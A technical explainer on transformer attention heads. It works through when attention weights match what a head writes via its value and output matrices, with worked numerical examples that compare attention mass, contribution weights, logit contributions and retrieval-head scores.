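# When attention weights match what an attention head writes: conditions on the value and output projections

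## How an attention head works and how its importance is scored

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Heads carry information from one token position to another. For example, to continue "The capital of France is", the model needs information at the last position that it can only get from "France", and a head has to carry it there. BERT-base, a fairly small model from 2018, has 144 heads, and many current models have more than a thousand.

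Researchers who want to know how a model reached its answer therefore need to know which heads matter and which tokens each head takes its information from. The easiest way is to look at the attention pattern, the set of non-negative weights, summing to one, that a head gives to the tokens it reads from. The model already computes these weights, but they describe only where the head reads. What it adds to the model's working state also depends on other parameters, so a head can put 60 percent of its attention on a token and take almost nothing from it. Scores that use only the pattern agree with scores that use the head's output under some conditions and contradict them under others, and those conditions can be stated exactly.

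Researchers argued over a looser version of this question in 2019. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Jain and Wallace found very different attention distributions that gave the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that researchers needed to distinguish whether an explanation looks sensible to a person from whether it correctly describes what the model used.

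### From the residual stream to the attention pattern

At every token position the model keeps a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds to it. Every head in the layer adds a vector, and so does the layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $o_i^{(l,h)}$ for the output of head $h$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ for the output of the MLP:

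$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(l,h)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

A layer cannot overwrite the stream. To erase something it has to add the negative of what is there.

Before a head reads the stream, the layer normalises it. The usual choice in recent models is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Write $\hat{x}_j$ for the normalised vector at position $j$. Because of this step, a token whose residual stream has grown very long does not for that reason have a larger effect through the head: the division removes the overall length. (Some architectures also normalise the output of the attention layer before they add it to the stream. The sums below then describe the vector before that extra step.)

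Each head has four matrices, and two of them produce the attention pattern. Take one head and drop its indices. The query position $i$ is the position where the head is going to write, and the source positions $j$ are the ones it can read from. In a model that generates text from left to right, $j$ runs from 1 to $i$. The head multiplies $\hat{x}_i$ by the matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_i$, and it multiplies each $\hat{x}_j$ by the matrix $W_K$ to get a key $k_j$. The inner product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, is the score of that source position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

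$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

For instance, scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Many models also rotate the queries and keys, but not the values, by an angle that depends on position before taking the inner product, so that the score can depend on distance.

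Softmax makes the attention weights at each query position add up to one, so a head must assign its full attention even when the text contains nothing useful to it. In such cases, a large part of the attention often goes to the first token in practice.

### What the head writes

The other two matrices decide what the head does with the tokens it reads. The value matrix $W_V$ turns each $\hat{x}_j$ into a value $v_j$ with $d_h$ entries. The head averages the values, using the attention weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the $d$ dimensions of the residual stream. Since matrix multiplication is linear, one can just as well apply $W_O$ to each value first and average afterwards:

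$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, w_j, \qquad w_j = \hat{x}_j W_V W_O$$

The write vector $w_j$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if it gave source position $j$ all of its attention. The head's output is the average of the write vectors, weighted by attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) used this weighted average to analyse BERT, and most later work on the subject starts from it too.

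Model code usually does the arithmetic in a different order. It concatenates the averaged values from all the heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. This gives the same result as splitting the matrix into blocks of rows, one per head, multiplying each head's averaged values by its block, and adding the products. McCormick (2025) suggests that the output matrix belongs with the values, and that it is clearer to apply the attention weights after it, even if code uses a different order for speed.

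The write vector $w_j$ has no index $i$ because every later position that reads from token $j$ through this head gets the same vector, with only the weight differing. Some models, such as BERT, add a bias $b_V$ to their values. Kobayashi and colleagues include this bias in the write vector, so that $w_j = (\hat{x}_j W_V + b_V) W_O$. Since the attention weights sum to one, the bias adds the same vector $b_V W_O$ to the head's output whatever the attention pattern is. But it still changes the length of each $w_j$, and therefore any score that depends on that length.

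The attention pattern comes from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the write vectors come from $W_V$ and $W_O$. Setting $W_O$ to zero makes the head write nothing, and replacing $W_O$ with its negative reverses the direction of everything the head writes, but neither change affects the attention pattern on the same input. McCormick quotes an account of transformer circuits that calls the two computations "largely independent". The qualifier "largely" matters because both computations read the same $\hat{x}_j$ and training adjusts all four matrices together, so a trained head's pattern may well be related to the size or direction of its write vectors. The architecture does not guarantee this relationship, so it has to be measured.

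In the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models that Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) study in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, groups of heads share keys and values. But each head has its own block of the output matrix, so two heads can have identical values for a token and still write different vectors.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and takes its inner product with each vector in the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. This inner product is the logit of $y$, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely continuation. If we hold the divisor of this last normalisation fixed and fold its gains into $u_y$, the logit is a sum to which each head contributes one term per source position. The divisor actually depends on the whole vector, so the terms affect each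 other a little.

### Measures that use the pattern alone

Attention mass is the simplest score. For a span $S$ of the text, such as the sentence that holds the answer to a question, it is the share of the head's attention that falls inside the span:

$$M_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

This measures how much of the head's attention goes to that passage. Long spans collect more attention than short ones by chance, so in a control experiment Gema and colleagues subtract the mass outside the span, scaled to the span's length. With $N$ source positions, $|S|$ of them in the span, the corrected score is $M_i(S) - \frac{|S|}{N-|S|}\,(1 - M_i(S))$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the text scores zero.

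The average weight on the first token, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i1}$ for a text of $T$ tokens, is the attention mass on a span of length one, averaged over query positions. Researchers use it to measure how much of a head's attention goes to the start of the text.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, without regard to which tokens get it:

$$E_i = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

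The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one token gets all the weight and $\ln i$ when all $i$ tokens get equal weight. Its exponential is easier to interpret, since it is roughly the number of tokens the head reads from.

The induction score looks for one particular behaviour. An induction head continues a repetition: where the text has contained "A B" and "A" comes up again, the head attends from the second A to the earlier B, and the model predicts B. HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads which Anthropic published in May 2026, includes a score for this. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, define it as the average attention weight over those pairs of query and source token that fit the literal case. Call the set of such pairs $P$, where the token before $j$ equals the token at $i$ and the token at $j$ is the one that follows $i$:

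$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \alpha_{ij}$$

An older version, the prefix matching score, measures the same thing on repeated random strings, whereas HeadVis uses ordinary text. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, researchers who tracked that score through training saw the number of heads with prefix matching rise sharply at an early stage, just when the model became much better at learning from its context. The score misses looser repetitions. Luger and colleagues show a head that attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", matching a rhyme where a standard induction head would match a word. That head then copies what it finds, as any induction head does, but the pair does not count because no token occurs twice in the way the formula requires.

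### Measures that use what the head writes

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the most direct correction, norm-weighted attention. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the write vector:

$$n_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert w_j \rVert$$

The score $n_{ij}$ is the length of the vector that source position $j$ adds to the head's output. It is the right score for measuring how much a head takes from a token, regardless of the direction of the result. HeadVis uses the same quantity, which it calls attention output norm, to pick token pairs for closer study. It defines a pair's output as the source token passed through the value and output matrices, then scaled by attention. By the triangle inequality, the scores $n_{ij}$ add up to at least the length of the head's output. Any excess is the length lost because the write vectors point in different directions and partly cancel.

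Contribution weights take the cancelling into account. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each weighted write vector onto the head's whole output and divide by the squared length of that output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i, \alpha_{ij} w_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, w_j)$$

The numerators add up to $\langle o_i, o_i \rangle$, so the contribution weights of one head at one query position sum to one, as attention weights do. Each weight is the share of the head's output that a token supplied. Unlike attention weights, a contribution weight can be negative, which happens when the token's write vector has a negative inner product with $o_i$, and other weights can then exceed one. When the write vectors nearly cancel, the denominator is very small and the shares can become very large,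 so the measure needs some care with heads that write almost nothing.

To compare heads, Cunningham and Cirone use a second version of the weights, which replaces the head's output with the summed output of all heads in the layer, in both the numerator and the denominator. The weights then sum to one over all heads and positions together. For attention on the first token, they take the mean over the heads of a layer, but they sum contribution weights over heads because each head has only part of the total. They also compute an entropy from contribution weights, after removing the signs and rescaling the weights to sum to one, so entropy is not specific to either family of measures.

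The logit contribution asks about one chosen token $y$, usually the right answer:

$$\phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \langle u_y, w_j \rangle$$

$\phi_{ij}$ estimates how much source position $j$, acting through this head, raises or lowers the logit of $y$ along the direct path from the head to the end of the model. Gema and colleagues leave the final normalisation out of the formula and call the result an approximation. They use it to find retrieval heads, which bring information from an earlier passage into the answer. To get one score per head, they add up the contributions from the span that holds the answer, subtract those from the rest of the text scaled down to the span's length, and average over all steps at which the model produces a token of the correct answer. In their made-up example, the span has 12 tokens in a context of 3,000. The span contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the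 other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, which scales down to 0.23 for 12 tokens.

The norm of the head's output, $\lVert o_i \rVert$, measures how much the head writes at position $i$ but doesn't show how much each source position contributed. It is close to zero when the head is idle at that position, whatever its attention weights are.

Unlike all of these measures, ablation changes the model. The experimenter removes or replaces the head's activity, runs the model again and measures the change in some result, such as the loss or the share of correct answers. Ablation is the only one of these measures that includes the effect of what later layers do with the head's output. Kadem and Zheng describe two common forms. Zero ablation sets the output to the zero vector, and mean ablation sets it to an average over a dataset, which keeps the activations closer to what the rest of the model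 normally receives. Gema and colleagues also use the term mean-ablation, but they replace the head's query with a fixed average query and leave the value and output matrices unchanged. The head's attention then becomes roughly even over the text, and the head still writes an average of the write vectors.

Activation patching copies a single head's activity from a run on a prompt with the relevant passage into a run on a prompt without it, then measures how much the right answer gains relative to the strongest wrong answer. This requires an extra run of the model for each head and each prompt, whereas a single run gives the logit contributions of all heads.

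### One head worked through

In a small example, a head has three source positions and the residual stream has two dimensions. The head's attention is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the write vectors are $(-0.1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the readout direction $u_y$ is $(1, 0)$. Weighted by attention, the write vectors become $(-0.06, 0)$, $(0, 0.6)$ and $(0.3, 0)$. The head writes their sum, $(0.24, 0.6)$, which has a length of about 0.65 and a squared length of 0.4176.

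| Source position | Attention | Norm-weighted attention | Contribution weight | Logit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

The contribution weight of position 2 is $(0.6 \times 0.6)/0.4176$, or 0.86, and the same calculation gives the other two. The norm-weighted scores sum to 0.96, well above the output vector's length of 0.65. The entropy of the attention pattern is 0.90, equivalent to equal attention over about two and a half tokens.

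The head gives most of its attention to position 1, followed by positions 2 and 3. By length and by share of the output, position 2 ranks first and position 1 last. For the chosen logit, the order by attention is reversed, since position 3 contributes the most, position 2 contributes nothing, and position 1 counts slightly against the answer. An analyst should decide in advance whether the sign matters. Ranked by absolute size, the logit contributions run 3, 1, 2, because position 1's is small but position 2's is zero.

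Contribution weights also depend on what the other heads in the layer write. Suppose those heads together write $(1.76, -0.6)$, so that the layer's output is $(2, 0)$. In the version of the measure that compares heads, the three positions then get −0.03, 0 and 0.15. Position 2 supplied 86 percent of the head's own output but supplies none of the layer's output, because the other heads cancel everything it wrote.

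The measured effect of removing a head depends on the method. Zero ablation removes the head's output of $(0.24, 0.6)$, which lowers the logit by 0.24 through the direct path. If the attention weights are instead set to one third for each position, the head writes about $(0.97, 0.67)$ and the logit rises by 0.73. The method also matters when removing a single token. Cunningham and Cirone set the token's write vector to zero and leave the other weights unchanged. Doing this to position 1 moves the head's logit contribution from 0.24 to 0.30. If attention to position 1 is instead blocked before the softmax, the remaining weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25 and the contribution rises to 0.75.

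### Three grades of agreement

To say that two measures "agree" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The strictest kind of agreement is proportional agreement. For a fixed head and query position, a measure $m_{ij}$ agrees proportionally with attention if there is a positive constant $k$ such that $m_{ij} = k\,\alpha_{ij}$ at every source position. A token with twice the attention then has twice the effect. The constant must be positive because a negative one would reverse the order of positions, as would happen if a head lowered the answer's logit by the same amount per unit of attention everywhere. The constant may also differ between query positions, in which case a score averaged over many of them can lose the proportionality that holds at each one.

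Position-order agreement means that the two measures rank the source positions of one head in the same order. Proportional agreement implies position-order agreement, but the converse is false. For example, values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01 have the same order as attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but are not a multiple of them. Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. In the example head, attention has a rank correlation of −1 with the logit contributions and −0.5 with both norm-weighted attention and the contribution weights. The last two measures have different values but rank the positions in the same order.

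Head-order agreement concerns the ranking of whole heads, after each measure has reduced a head to one number. It does not follow even from proportional agreement, because each head can have its own constant of proportionality. Suppose one head puts 0.8 of its attention on the answer span and raises the answer's logit by 0.1 per unit of attention, while another puts 0.4 there and raises it by 0.5 per unit. Attention is proportional to contribution within each head, but it ranks the first head higher even though the contributions are 0.08 and 0.20. Heads can also be ranked correctly when the positions within them are not. If the span is positions 2 and 3 of the example head, that head has an attention mass of 0.4 and a logit contribution of 0.3. It ranks above a head with 0.2 and 0.1 on both measures, although the order of positions inside the example head is reversed.

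The grade of agreement needed depends on the use. Reading an attention heat map as percentages of influence assumes proportional agreement. Identifying the token that a head relied on most requires position-order agreement, or at least agreement about the top position. Choosing heads for an ablation experiment requires head-order agreement, and most published tests are of this kind. For example, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ranks all the heads of a model by prefix matching score and removes the top 1 percent and then the top 3 percent. This reduces the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt much more than removing the same number of random heads. The result is good evidence that the score finds heads that matter for this ability, but weaker evidence about the order of heads within the top few percent. It does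 not show whether the attention weights within any one of those heads are proportional to what the head writes.

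## When attention weights match contributions to one output direction

The logit contribution of a source position is its attention weight times $\langle u_y, w_j \rangle$, the amount by which the head would raise the logit of token $y$ if it gave that position all of its attention. Call this amount the readout of the position and write it $r_j$:

$$r_j = \langle u_y, w_j \rangle, \qquad \phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, r_j$$

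Softmax weights are never zero, so the logit contributions are a fixed positive multiple of the attention weights if and only if the readout is the same positive number at every source position. Gema and colleagues prove a related result (Proposition 1, in an appendix) for the score they use to find retrieval heads. Both the result and the score cover only the direct path from the head to the logits.

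The readout depends only on the component of the write vector $w_j$ along $u_y$. The perpendicular component adds nothing to the logit of $y$, however long it is. Gema and colleagues state their results in terms of the coefficient of $u_y$, $r_j / \lVert u_y \rVert^2$, which equals 1 when the head writes exactly $u_y$. They note that the factor $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$ cancels when one ranks heads, because all heads share it. This is right for a single step, but an answer often has several tokens, and tokens with longer unembedding vectors count for more in an average over steps.

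### Comparing a span with the rest of the text

The score of Gema and colleagues compares the relevant span $S$ with everything outside it. With $N$ source positions in total, let $\lambda = \frac{|S|}{N-|S|}$ be the ratio of the span's length to the length of the rest. Then

$$\Phi^+ = \sum_{j \in S} \phi_{ij}, \qquad \Phi^- = \lambda \sum_{j \notin S} \phi_{ij}$$

and the span contrast is $\Phi^+ - \Phi^-$. The second quantity is what a stretch of ordinary context as long as the span contributes on average. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position has a contrast of zero.

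In the paper's illustrative example, the contrast is $4.7 - 0.23 = 4.47$. Without scaling by length, it would be $4.7 - 58.3$, or about −54.

Some detectors take the attention a head gives to a passage while the model produces the answer and subtract the attention it gives that passage at other steps. Gema and colleagues point out in their Proposition 3 that a head scores zero on this comparison if it attends to the passage with the same weights at every step. The span contrast can still detect such a head because it compares positions within one step.

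### Proposition 1

Suppose the readout has the same value $r$ at every source position. Then

$$\Phi^+ - \Phi^- = r \left( M_i(S) - \lambda\,(1 - M_i(S)) \right)$$

The bracket, which we call $A_i(S)$, is the attention mass on the span, corrected for the span's length. To prove the result, we replace each $\phi_{ij}$ by $\alpha_{ij}\, r$ and factor $r$ out of both sums, which leaves the attention mass inside the span, $M_i(S)$, and the mass outside it, $1 - M_i(S)$.

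The head in the illustrative example does not meet this condition. If its readout were constant, the contributions from all positions would add up to $r$, so $r$ would be $4.7 + 58.3 = 63$. "Kiasma", one token in the span, has a weight of 0.08, so it would add 5.0 to the logit of the answer, "Yuki", but it adds only 1.3.

Per unit of attention, this head raises "Yuki" slightly more from irrelevant text than from the relevant span. The span has at least 0.08 of the attention, so its average readout is at most $4.7/0.08$, or about 59. The rest of the text has at most 0.92, so its average is at least $58.3/0.92$, or about 63. Gema and colleagues use "Kiasma" to illustrate how the output matrices can make up for moderate attention, but the high contrast in their numbers comes from where the head attends. The span's 12 tokens receive an average of at least 0.0067 of the attention each, while the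 other tokens average at most 0.0003. An invented example is not evidence about trained heads, but this one shows that a large contrast can arise even when the head writes no more per unit of attention from the span than from other text.

A negative constant readout reverses the ranking. With attention weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a readout of −0.5 at every token, the contributions are −0.30, −0.15 and −0.05. For spans, Gema and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that the sign of the contrast is the product of the signs of $r$ and $A_i(S)$. They add that a head that suppresses the answer gets a negative score, but this holds only if the head gives the span more than its proportionate share of attention. For example, if a head puts 0.01 of its attention on a 10-token span in a 100-token text and has a readout of −1 at every token, $A_i(S)$ is $0.01 - 0.11 = -0.10$. The contrast is then $+0.10$,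 although the head lowers the answer's logit by 1 in total.

A negative score is also ambiguous, because it can come from a head that reads the span and suppresses the answer or from one that promotes the answer but reads mostly elsewhere. Gema and colleagues describe their lowest-scoring heads as the second kind. We can't tell the two kinds apart from the score alone, but we could by looking at $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$ separately.

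### The condition in terms of the matrices

A constant readout is a property of the write vectors, which depend on the text as well as on the head's parameters. To separate the two, move the value and output matrices to the other side of the inner product:

$$r_j = \hat{x}_j W_V W_O u_y^\top = \langle \hat{x}_j, p_y \rangle, \qquad p_y = u_y W_O^\top W_V^\top$$

The vector $p_y$ is the answer's readout direction pulled back through the output matrix and then the value matrix. It has $d$ entries, like the inputs, and for a given head and answer token it is the same for every text. Proposition 1 requires every input to have the same inner product with $p_y$, which means that any two inputs may differ only in directions perpendicular to $p_y$.

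Here is a small case with a residual stream of three dimensions and a head of two:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_y = (1, 0, 0)$$

Pulling $u_y$ back through $W_O$ gives $(1, 1)$, and pulling that back through $W_V$ gives $p_y = (1, 1, 1)$. The readout of a position is therefore the sum of the entries of its input. The last column of the table shows contributions to a second token, whose unembedding vector is $(0, 1, 0)$.

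| Source position | Input | Write vector | Attention | Contribution to $y$ | Contribution to the second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 3, −2) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three write vectors are quite different, but each has a first entry of 1, so attention is exactly proportional to the contribution to $y$. For the second token, attention does not even rank the contributions in the right order. This agreement holds for one output direction at a time, so a heat map that is accurate for one possible answer can be misleading for another.

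Whether the weights match the contributions also depends on the text. If position 3 held the input $(1, 1, 1)$ instead, its write vector would be $(3, 3, 0)$ and its readout would be 3. It would then contribute as much to $y$ as position 2 does, with a third of the attention weight.

Training could produce matrices that give a constant readout on any text only by making $p_y$ zero, because the differences between possible inputs cover all $d$ directions and $p_y$ would have to be perpendicular to all of them. Without a value bias, the head would then never affect the logit of $y$. A value bias adds the same amount, $\langle b_V W_O, u_y \rangle$, to every readout, so it can make the constant nonzero. In a model without value biases, a constant nonzero readout always depends partly on the text. Such a readout would also be strange for a retrieval head, because the attention weights sum to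 one and the head would therefore add $r$ to the answer's logit wherever it attends.

### Equal averages are enough

Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition. Gema and colleagues do not ask whether it is necessary, but a direct derivation from the definitions shows that it is not. Write $M$ for $M_i(S)$, and take the average readout inside and outside the span, weighted by attention:

$$\bar{r}_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij} r_j, \qquad \bar{r}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{1-M} \sum_{j \notin S} \alpha_{ij} r_j$$

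The span contrast is then $M\,\bar{r}_{\text{in}} - \lambda (1-M)\,\bar{r}_{\text{out}}$. If the two averages are equal, their common value factors out and the formula of Proposition 1 holds again, even if the individual readouts vary widely.

One can also calculate the error when the averages differ. Let $\bar{r} = M\,\bar{r}_{\text{in}} + (1-M)\,\bar{r}_{\text{out}}$ be the average over all positions, which is the head's total contribution to the logit, and let $D = \bar{r}_{\text{in}} - \bar{r}_{\text{out}}$. Then $\bar{r}_{\text{in}} = \bar{r} + (1-M)D$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{out}} = \bar{r} - MD$. Substituting these into the contrast and using $1 + \lambda = \frac{N}{N-|S|}$ gives

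$$\Phi^+ - \Phi^- = \bar{r}\, A_i(S) + \frac{N}{N-|S|}\, M(1-M)\, D$$

The first term is what attention predicts, and the second is the error. Since $M$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the error is zero exactly when $D$ is zero. (Any number is some multiple of any other non-zero number, so the claim needs a constant chosen in advance. $\bar{r}$ is the natural choice, as it equals $r$ in the case that Proposition 1 covers.)

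In an example with four positions, the first two form the span. The attention weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the readouts are 1, 4, 1 and 5, so the contributions are 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The attention-weighted average readout is 2 both inside the span ($1.2/0.6$) and outside it ($0.8/0.4$). The contrast is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, which is twice the corrected attention mass of 0.2, as the formula predicts. But from largest to smallest, the order of the positions is 1, 3, 2, 4 by attention and 2, 4, 1, 3 by contribution, a rank correlation of −0.6. An analyst who confirms that attention mass predicts the contrast for a span therefore still doesn't know how much each token inside it contributes.

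Agreement on every possible span is a much stronger requirement. It includes spans of one token, for which the equation requires each position's readout to equal the average of the others. This is possible only if all the readouts are equal, so in this case the condition of Proposition 1 is necessary as well as sufficient.

The factor $M(1-M)$ is at most 1/4 and becomes small when a head puts nearly all its attention on one side of the boundary. If a head puts 95 percent of its attention in a short span, the error is less than a twentieth of $D$. Attention mass then tracks that head's contrast well, with a constant close to the head's average readout in the span.

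### Why the ranking of heads can still be wrong

Even if every head has a constant readout, attention mass may not rank the heads correctly, because the constant can differ between heads. Each head has its own $W_V$ and $W_O$, and hence its own $p_y$. Multiplying one head's output matrix by ten multiplies its constant by ten but does not change its attention pattern on the same input.

In a long text, where the length correction is tiny, a head with 0.8 of its attention on the span and a constant of 0.1 therefore has a smaller contrast than a head with 0.2 of its attention there and a constant of 1. If two heads have positive constants and positive corrected masses, the one with more attention on the span has the larger contrast unless its constant is small enough to offset its lead in attention. For example, a head with four times the attention has the larger contrast if its constant is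 more than a quarter of the other's. So attention mass is fairly safe for separating heads with very different masses if their constants are similar, but unreliable for ordering heads with similar masses.

The same thing can happen between the steps of one answer, because the constant depends on the token the model is producing and the score averages over all the answer's tokens. Suppose a head has a corrected mass of 0.8 and a constant of 0.1 at one step, and a corrected mass of 0.2 and a constant of 1 at the next. Its average contrast is 0.14, but multiplying its average mass of 0.5 by its average constant of 0.55 gives 0.275, nearly twice as much. Proposition 1 holds exactly at both steps, but the average attention mass overstates the head's effect because the mass is larger at the step where the constant is smaller.

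### The token-matching score as a special case

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They use the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that the model can only answer by repeating the sentence. One needle is a tip about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park.

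A head gets credit at a step of the answer if the token with its largest attention weight lies in the needle and is the same token as the one the model is generating. Write $t_j$ for the token at source position $j$, $j^*$ for the position with the largest weight and $S$ for the needle:

$$\text{credit}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j^* \in S \text{ and } t_{j^*} = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

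The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit. A head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues average this score over about 600 tests per model and call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1. Between 3 and 6 percent of heads meet that threshold, and between 45 and 73 percent score exactly zero.

The formula contains neither $W_V$ nor $W_O$. Proposition 2 of Gema and colleagues gives three assumptions under which it nevertheless agrees with the span contrast:

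- W1: the head copies. Its write vector at each position is roughly the unembedding vector of the token there, $w_j \approx u_{t_j}$.
- W2: the unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular.
- W3: attention is concentrated, so that the weight at $j^*$ is far larger than any other.

From W1 and W2, the readout is about $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$ wherever the source token is $y$ and about zero everywhere else. $\Phi^+$ is then $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$ times the attention on copies of $y$ in the needle. The needle's content is foreign to the surrounding text, so $y$ rarely occurs outside it and $\Phi^-$ is negligible. By W3, almost all that remains is the term for $j^*$:

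$$\Phi^+ - \Phi^- \approx \lVert u_y \rVert^2\, \alpha_{ij^*} \cdot \text{credit}_i$$

The span contrast is positive when the head gets credit and about zero otherwise, so Wu and colleagues' score is a thresholded version of it. Gema and colleagues conclude that the two measures rank heads identically on such a trial.

The match with the threshold in that last step works only if one treats small contrasts as zero. For example, a head with 0.9 of its attention on the first token of the text and 0.05 on the right token in the needle gets no credit, but its contrast is $0.05\,\lVert u_y \rVert^2$, which is above zero. The rankings also agree only up to ties, because credit is all or nothing. A head with a weight of 0.4 on the right token gets the same credit as one with 0.9.

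Averaging over steps can turn these ties into reversals. Suppose one head gets credit at every step with a weight of 0.4 and spreads the rest of its attention thinly over thousands of tokens. Another gets credit at 60 percent of steps with a weight of 0.9 and attends to irrelevant text at the others. The first head has the higher retrieval score (1.0 versus 0.6) but the lower average contrast (0.40 versus 0.54, in units of $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$).

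W1 also assumes that every head writes $u_{t_j}$ at full length, which removes the problem of different constants. If head $h$ instead writes $s_h u_{t_j}$, with its own positive factor $s_h$, the contrast is still positive exactly when it was before, but the order of the heads now depends on $s_h$, which the retrieval score does not include.

### Copying heads and the constant readout

Under W1 and W2, the readout in units of $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$ is one on the answer token and near zero on all others, so it depends on position about as sharply as possible. Gema and colleagues' claim that a constant readout is the defining property of a head that copies literally therefore conflicts with their own Proposition 2. The claim is correct if it is limited to positions where the value vector encodes the answer token, because the readout is the same at all of them, as they also write. Proposition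 1 requires the readout to be the same at all source positions, which for a copying head would require a text consisting only of the answer token, repeated.

Their example, the induction head, has the same difficulty. In a text of the form "A B … A C … A", the head may attend from the last A to both B and C. If it copies the tokens it attends to, attention on B raises the logit of B, but attention on C does not.

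For copying heads, attention mass works because the attention is concentrated, as W3 requires. For example, one copying head might put 0.5 of its attention on the answer token, 0.3 on other tokens of the needle and 0.2 elsewhere. On the same needle, a second might put 0.1 on the answer token, 0.7 on one other needle token, 0.1 on the remaining needle tokens and 0.1 elsewhere. Their attention masses are 0.8 and 0.9, but their contrasts, in units of $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$, are 0.5 and 0.1. Mass exceeds contrast by the attention on needle tokens other than the answer. If a head puts almost no attention on those tokens, mass and contrast nearly coincide, even though the readout is far from constant.

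The token match also scores these two heads correctly. It gives credit to the first but not to the second, which would get full credit without it. Under W1 and W2, the test $t_{j^*} = y$ gives 1 when the readout is $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$ and 0 when the readout is zero, so it substitutes for the missing output term. It is a guess about what the head writes, based on the text and on the assumption that heads copy. *Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) includes the match when it describes the score in words but omits it from the printed formula, which requires only that the most-attended token lie in the needle. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps both requirements.

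When W1 is false, the guess can be wrong in either direction. A head may read the answer token but write something unrelated, and still get credit. Or it may read "Kiasma", write in the direction of "Yuki", and get no credit. Gema and colleagues report that the top head's mean retrieval score falls from 0.97 on the literal test to 0.03 on a test whose questions the model cannot answer by matching words.

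The guess seems good on literal tests. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5 percent of the total, every model they tested fell below 50 on the needle test, while masking random heads reduced performance much less. This supports the claim that high-scoring heads write something useful for copying. It does not test W1 directly, because a head could help later layers find the answer without writing the answer's unembedding vector.

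### Heads with the same pattern and different output matrices

Corollary 2 of Gema and colleagues concerns scores that add up attention on relevant positions, possibly with non-negative weights $g_j$:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in R_i} g_j\, \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $i$ runs over the steps of the answer and $R_i$ is the set of relevant positions. The sum does not depend on $W_O$, so heads with identical attention patterns get the same score even if their output matrices differ. For example, three such heads could write $u_y$, nothing and $-u_y$ from every relevant position. Their effects on the answer's logit would then be positive, zero and negative, respectively.

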